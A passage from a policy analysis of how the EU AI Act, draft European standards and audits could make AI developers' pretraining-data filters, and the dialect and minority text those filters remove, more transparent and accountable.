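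The scores measure how well a developer completed the template, so a developer can get full marks for data processing without revealing whose writing its filters removed. The most useful detail for minority languages came from an optional field, where SpeakLeash, a Polish project, reported that Bielik's data included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian.

The large developers began publishing later and received worse grades. In August, just after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported mostly C grades for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. The lab criticised Microsoft for writing that it "may" use certain measures against illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it did. It also found that xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material. Most developers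 named Common Crawl as a source without naming the snapshots, so outsiders can't estimate what a developer's filter deleted by running a similar one over the same pages.

*GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab's running count, now includes 80 summaries and lists another 46 models that seem to need one. GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has a C, and both have a D+ for usefulness. According to the lab, the AI Office is investigating whether developers comply.

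### The draft European standards

A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is drafting two standards that could turn Article 10's general criteria into procedures. If the Commission officially cites the final versions, providers that follow them will be presumed to comply.

The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to run, describes one standard for datasets and another for bias. The dataset standard, prEN 18284, defines ways to measure whether data is representative, relevant, complete and correct. The bias standard, prEN 18283, covers bias in data and algorithms, but only if neither the provider nor the organisation using the system intended it.

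The bias standard may not apply to the gap left when a developer removes virology on purpose, because the developer intends that gap. It could still apply when a filter for abuse also removes harmless dialect, which the developer doesn't intend. A developer could try to escape the standard by describing every loss as intended, but admitting that it meant to remove a minority's speech would be a poor defence against a discrimination claim.

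#### Progress so far

In February 2026, the committee planned to send both drafts to the Commission by 15 June. National standards bodies would then comment and vote in a public enquiry. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed both standards as under development in July. DIN, Germany's standards body, now lists a draft of the bias standard dated November 2026 on its page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its page for the dataset standard, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, lists no draft, so that standard is probably further behind.

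The committee's quality management standard gives some idea of how long its other standards might take. The draft received 1,288 comments and failed to win enough votes in an enquiry that closed in January 2026, but the final version was out by July. At a similar pace, the bias standard would be ready well before Article 10 applies in December 2027.

*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines both drafts as they stood in June 2025. Davenport convenes the working group that is writing them. The dataset draft had sections on raw data, labels and keeping test data independent. None of the headings he showed mentions filtering, which would presumably belong under raw data. He noted that help was welcome with the bias draft's section on how to measure bias.

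Davenport also explained why nobody was standardising the permission to use special category data, which was then in Article 10(5) and is now in Article 4a. He said that it was a conditional permission and not a requirement, that there was little earlier work to draw on, and that the committee lacked the specific knowledge. He asked how anyone could standardise the phrases "cannot be effectively fulfilled" and "strictly necessary". If there is still no standard, a provider that wants to use data on ethnicity to test its filter will have to interpret those phrases itself.

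#### Who should decide what counts as bias?

Under Article 43 of the Act, most providers of the high-risk systems in Annex III assess their own compliance. Providers would therefore often use the standards as a checklist, so the choices of the people who write the standards would matter a great deal.

Critics doubt that technical committees should make these choices. *Standardised bias*, an article on the limits of European standards bodies, raises problems of feasibility, legitimacy and fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry after the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about how open and inclusive the process was. The Ombudsman wrote to the European Commission's president that the Commission's reply had clarified several aspects of its oversight (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

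The committee also surveyed its own membership in 2025. It received 146 responses from 195 eligible participants but couldn't fully guarantee that these were representative. Engineers could reasonably standardise how providers measure a difference between groups, while legislators and courts decide how large a difference is acceptable.

### Publishing removal rates by group

Stranisci and colleagues propose that developers release their filters' word lists, along with figures on how often the filters flag text involving different identity groups. Anyone could then run a published list and check the figures, whereas only a regulator or an auditor could check the figures for a secret filter.

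Publishing inaccurate figures could be worse than publishing none. The usual dialect classifier misclassified more than half of the C4 web pages that native speakers checked. The percentages in Stranisci and colleagues' own audit exclude every sentence that no filter flagged. Similar figures could make a developer look much better or worse than it deserved, and the developer might have to guess people's ethnicity or sexual orientation to produce them.

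A shared collection of test texts would avoid much of this. Volunteers would donate texts in several dialects, so nobody would have to guess the dialect of a web page. Editors would write a standard version of each text, and every developer would report the percentage of each set that its filter removes. With 2,000 texts in a dialect, a measured removal rate of 10 percent would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points.

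The collection would measure how a filter treats a dialect, but not how much dialect text the filter removed from the actual crawl. Developers could also adjust their filters to pass the test, so whoever maintains the collection would need to keep some texts secret and replace them regularly.

Stranisci and colleagues worry that people could misuse findings like theirs to argue against hate speech laws. Reporting both the abuse that filters miss and the harmless text they delete would make this harder. Of the 257,210 sentences in their audit that passed all four pretraining filters, one guardrail put 2,948 in its category for toxicity and harmful representation. The guardrail also makes many mistakes, so people would have to read a sample of these sentences before treating the number as a count of missed abuse.

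### Justifying each filter in writing

Annex XI already requires developers to give reasons for their main design choices. Warso and colleagues would also have them publish enough detail about each filtering method for readers to understand why the developer used it. Developers would also report whether the filtering had undergone an ethical review and, if so, who did it and what they concluded.

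Written reasons can easily turn into boilerplate, such as "We remove harmful content to keep users safe," which would justify any threshold. They would be more useful if they had to include the trade-off behind the threshold. A developer that chose 0.1, for example, would have to defend the judgment that keeping a harmful document is nine times as bad as deleting a harmless one, and a critic could dispute that ratio.

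If the filter's scores aren't true probabilities, the developer could report counts from labelled samples instead. Deleting twenty more harmless documents to catch one more harmful one could be acceptable for instructions on spreading a virus, but would be hard to defend for swearing.

### Consulting affected communities

According to Stranisci and colleagues, developers should consult members of affected groups about how pretraining data represents them, because developers can't define what counts as erasing an identity through machine learning alone. Developers could then test their filters on material those people consider important. The researchers also want data collection to follow the principle of data sovereignty, which gives communities such as Indigenous peoples control over data about them.

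However, members of a community may disagree with each other. The audit's two readers made the same decision about 85 percent of the sentences, but their agreement scored only 0.46 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Sentences about sex work show how hard it is to decide what to filter. In their comments, the readers marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences treated sex workers as commodities, and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible. Yet one sentence in the first group promotes webcam performers, and one in the second promotes call girls in Hyderabad in much the same tone. Sex workers might have drawn the line elsewhere, and they might also have disagreed with one another.

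Consultation is still useful for finding mistakes that most members of a group would recognise, such as a filter that treats "queer" as an insult wherever it appears. When a community is divided on a question, the developer has to decide, and should record the disagreement instead of citing the consultation as consent. Someone outside the company would also need to check whom it consulted, because a developer could easily choose people who already agree with it.

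### Letting auditors read what was removed

A test collection contains only the kinds of text that somebody thought to include, so it can miss unexpected filtering errors. O'Brien and colleagues read a sample of the text their biology filter had deleted and found an article about a cancelled basketball tournament. A regulator could require developers to keep such samples and show them to vetted auditors. The Digital Services Act already lets vetted researchers request data from very large online platforms. Schnurr suggests a similar arrangement, in which a regulator or trusted third party could receive the most sensitive information about a model.

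The auditors would need to read only a small random sample of the removed documents. If they read 1,070 and half are harmless, the margin of error for that share is about 3 percentage points, whether the filter removed a million documents or a billion. But if only 1 percent of the removed documents are in a particular dialect, the sample would contain about 11 of them. To estimate the error rate for that dialect as precisely, the auditors would need about 1,070 removed documents in it, which someone would first have to find.

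#### The secrecy problem

Publishing a list of everything that a hazardous-knowledge filter removed would show people who want that knowledge where to find it. It would also weaken the filter's main protection, which is the difficulty of collecting good data for retraining, particularly if the removed documents came from a public crawl. Publishing the classifier could be almost as bad, because anyone could run it over Common Crawl and rebuild the list.

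The danger of disclosure comes mainly from filters that remove hazardous material, such as information about weapons. The blocklist used for C4, by contrast, won't help anyone build a weapon. Developers could publish the rules of their toxicity and quality filters, along with samples of deleted text, after removing personal data and illegal material. The Commission's reasons for confidentiality in the public summary are commercial, so they don't settle how to treat hazardous documents.

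Auditors of a hazardous-knowledge filter could divide the removed documents by classifier score. In *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier at its milder threshold would have kept about eight in nine of the documents that the blocklist alone removed, and most unnecessary deletions are probably among those. Doctors and biologists could read a sample of these low-scoring documents under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, and a few people with security clearance could read a sample of the rest. A low score doesn't guarantee that a document is safe, so even the doctors and biologists should work on the developer's premises.

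Auditors can also test a filter without seeing what it removed. A medical association could submit 1,000 ordinary papers on hepatitis and learn only how many the filter would delete. A count of 400 would show the association that the filter was too broad, while an attacker who saw that count would learn almost nothing. The developer would have to prevent people from submitting documents one at a time, since that would let them use the filter to identify dangerous documents.

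A developer relying on Article 4a to process sensitive personal data couldn't show an outside auditor a sample labelled by ethnicity, because the article bars other parties from seeing such data. The auditor could instead write the analysis program, have the developer's staff run it, and receive only totals.

When an audit is secret, the public can't check the auditors' judgement, and auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be lenient. Having a regulator choose the auditors would help, as would having two teams read the same sample separately and publish how often they agreed.

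### Testing the finished model instead

Regulators could also test what the model does instead of regulating its corpus. For example, they could check hiring tools against the four-fifths rule, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi propose, or run a matched test like the Viennese company's. Developers, customers and regulators can all run such tests without seeing the data, so nobody has to disclose trade secrets or hazardous documents. The results also measure the effects on people, which may be small even when a filter deletes a lot of dialect, if the model still interprets the dialect well.

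A test can find only the problems somebody looks for. There are too many combinations of dialect, subject and task to test them all, and a small developer won't think of the same ones as a hospital. Warso and colleagues argue that better information about training data would help companies choose their tests. If a developer disclosed that its filter removed half of all text in one dialect, its customers would know which dialect to test first.

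Testing the model also reveals gaps only after the developer has paid for pretraining, and replacing the missing text may require further training. Checking the filter beforehand would cost much less. If the courts decide that Article 10's criteria for training data cover pretraining, testing the model wouldn't meet them.

The standards committee is working on documents that could make such tests more consistent. According to ETUC, one sets out methods for evaluating systems that process language. Another is about how the diversity of languages affects the tasks these systems perform, and it covers all dialects and variants, "whether official or not".

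### Official guidance on safety removals

Providers can't currently be sure that training data counts as complete if developers have deliberately removed material from it for safety. The Commission could settle this in its promised guidelines on high-risk systems by stating that removing data for safety is compatible with Article 10 if the removal is documented. Providers would then have less reason to avoid models whose developers had removed dangerous biology from the training data, and national authorities would know what evidence to ask for.

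Companies could describe every deletion as a safety measure, including a toxicity filter's mistakes. The guidance could limit this by protecting only removals aimed at a specific, serious harm. The provider would also have to show that it had tested the system for its intended purpose and replaced whatever it safely could. The provider would need an estimate from the model's developer of how much harmless text the filter deleted, which would give developers a commercial reason to produce one.

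Under those terms, a diagnostic tool could qualify even if its training data lacked instructions for making a virus more infectious, as long as the company had added the missing research on hepatitis. A hiring tool that made errors on Viennese dialect wouldn't qualify, because losing the dialect from its training data had no safety benefit.

Guidance can't bind the Court of Justice, so it would reduce the legal uncertainty without removing it. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other groups, criticises the Digital Omnibus on AI for relying more on future standards and guidance. But the paper also argues that timely guidance would have given companies more legal certainty than delaying the high-risk rules. The groups would probably accept guidance that explains a duty but oppose guidance that weakens one.

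### Whose priorities conflict

Researchers who work on hazardous knowledge worry most about dangerous documents that a filter misses, so O'Brien and colleagues accepted many unnecessary deletions. A public list of the removed papers would defeat the purpose of their work. Researchers who study toxicity have less reason to favour secrecy or deletion, and Li and colleagues found advantages in adding toxic text to pretraining data.

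Developers' commercial reasons for secrecy vary. A team that already publishes its data loses little by describing its filters, which may be why small open projects such as Apertus have some of the best grades for their summaries. Blankvoort and colleagues offered to discuss their findings with the four developers that had published official summaries. By the time they wrote the paper, only the Apertus team had responded, promising to take the criticisms into account in its next summary. The AI Accountability Lab accuses most developers of ticking boxes to avoid real compliance. A more charitable explanation for some of the vague answers is that the template encourages them.

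The sharpest disagreement may be among people who want to protect minorities. Researchers such as Stranisci and colleagues want developers to measure how filters treat each group, which may require sensitive data for some groups. EDRi objects to Article 4a's permission to use such data, even with its safeguards. It argues that AI tools can easily re-identify people in pseudonymised data. It also points out that the permission now covers systems that aren't high-risk, where regulators will find misuse harder to detect because most of the Act's requirements don't apply. EDRi fears that using sensitive data in AI will become normal instead of exceptional.

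For filters, texts donated by volunteers could satisfy both sides, because the developer wouldn't need to infer anything about the people who wrote the web pages. Volunteers can also refuse more freely than someone whose job or grant depends on the organisation asking. But donated texts can't replace information about a system's real applicants or patients, so the disagreement over Article 4a would remain for hiring tools and other systems in use.
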